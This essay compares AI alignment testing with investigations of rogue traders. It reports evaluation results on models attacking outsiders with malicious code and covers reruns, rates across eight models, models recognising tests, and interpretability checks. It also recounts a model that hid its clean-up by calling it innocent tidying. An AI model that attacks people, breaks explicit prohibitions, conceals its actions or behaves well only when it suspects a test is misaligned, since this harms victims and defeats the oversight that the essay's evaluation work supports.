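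Interviews with fund managers are useful partly because a manager who signs a false answer faces consequences, whereas a model's answer doesn't bind anyone. But the answer does show what the model can work out when asked, which helped AISI rule out ignorance as the explanation for the attack. An assessor who only observed the attack might have concluded that Mythos 5 needed better information, while one who only asked questions might have concluded it was safe.

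### Running the same day again

An allocator can't rerun January 1995 without the Kobe earthquake to see whether Leeson would still have increased his bets. An assessor can come close to this with a model by saving the situation and rerunning it from the same point, changing one detail at a time. The model won't remember the earlier runs, whereas a manager would notice if an investigator repeated an interview.

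AISI used this to find an instruction that did change Mythos 5's conduct. When it added a section to the 16 clarifications telling the model not to attack, the attack continued in 3 of 25 runs, down from all 25. That difference is far too large to be chance. Facts about the victim had not stopped the model, but an explicit prohibition usually did. The remaining 3 runs should still alarm a developer, because 12 percent is a very high failure rate for such a prohibition. With only 25 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

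A few thousand runs would narrow that range and could reveal rarer failures, whereas fund investigators have to judge a manager from a single career.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether the behaviour was peculiar to one incident. They placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
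|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
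| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models never attempted the attack, but their reasoning suggests that one zero is more trustworthy than the other. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be too difficult, so it might behave worse if the attack were easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because most of its runs ended early when it ran out of space for its reasoning.

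The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. The newer models raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. These results fit both explanations. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more often than it would have on the real internet, because in 89 percent of runs it said that its tools' responses were fabricated. The attacks still broke its instructions.

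This limits the advantage of repeatable testing. Every replay is itself a test, so repeating an unconvincing scenario a thousand times only measures more precisely how the model behaves in unconvincing scenarios. More convincing scenarios help. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, described tests that varied details such as the model's freedom to act and the threat of replacement. None of the models could reliably distinguish these tests from records of real use. That result is from April, and assessors will have to repeat the comparison for each new model.

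Assessors can also examine a model's internal states, which nobody could do with Leeson. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one AI model to turn another's internal activity into a written description, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. An accurate reconstruction means the description carried much of the original information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports another case, in which an earlier Mythos model described its own clean-up as innocent tidying while its internal activity matched patterns associated with concealment.

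These descriptions can be wrong, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. One way to check is to weaken the internal signal associated with suspicion of a test, run the same scenario again, and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found more misbehaviour in some tests. The same kind of experiment on Mythos 5.2 could provide the estimate that cheema wanted, but it requires access to the model's weights, so an outside assessor would need the developer's cooperation.

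A bad result from a test is more informative than a good one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation, because Mythos 5's reasoning did so while it was attacking a real person. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low.

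Good test results need support from records of ordinary use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that one earlier model's most concerning behaviour emerged only after Anthropic's staff had begun using it internally under monitoring. Banks have similarly learned to check traders every day instead of once at hiring.

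The controls that banks use against rogue traders partly apply to AI models. They work because a trader's positions leave records with other people, and a model's actions often do too if the developer keeps the logs out of the model's reach. But there are no records of how a model would behave in situations that haven't yet arisen. Repeated testing, which fund investigators have no equivalent of, can provide some of the missing evidence, but it becomes less useful as models get better at recognising tests.
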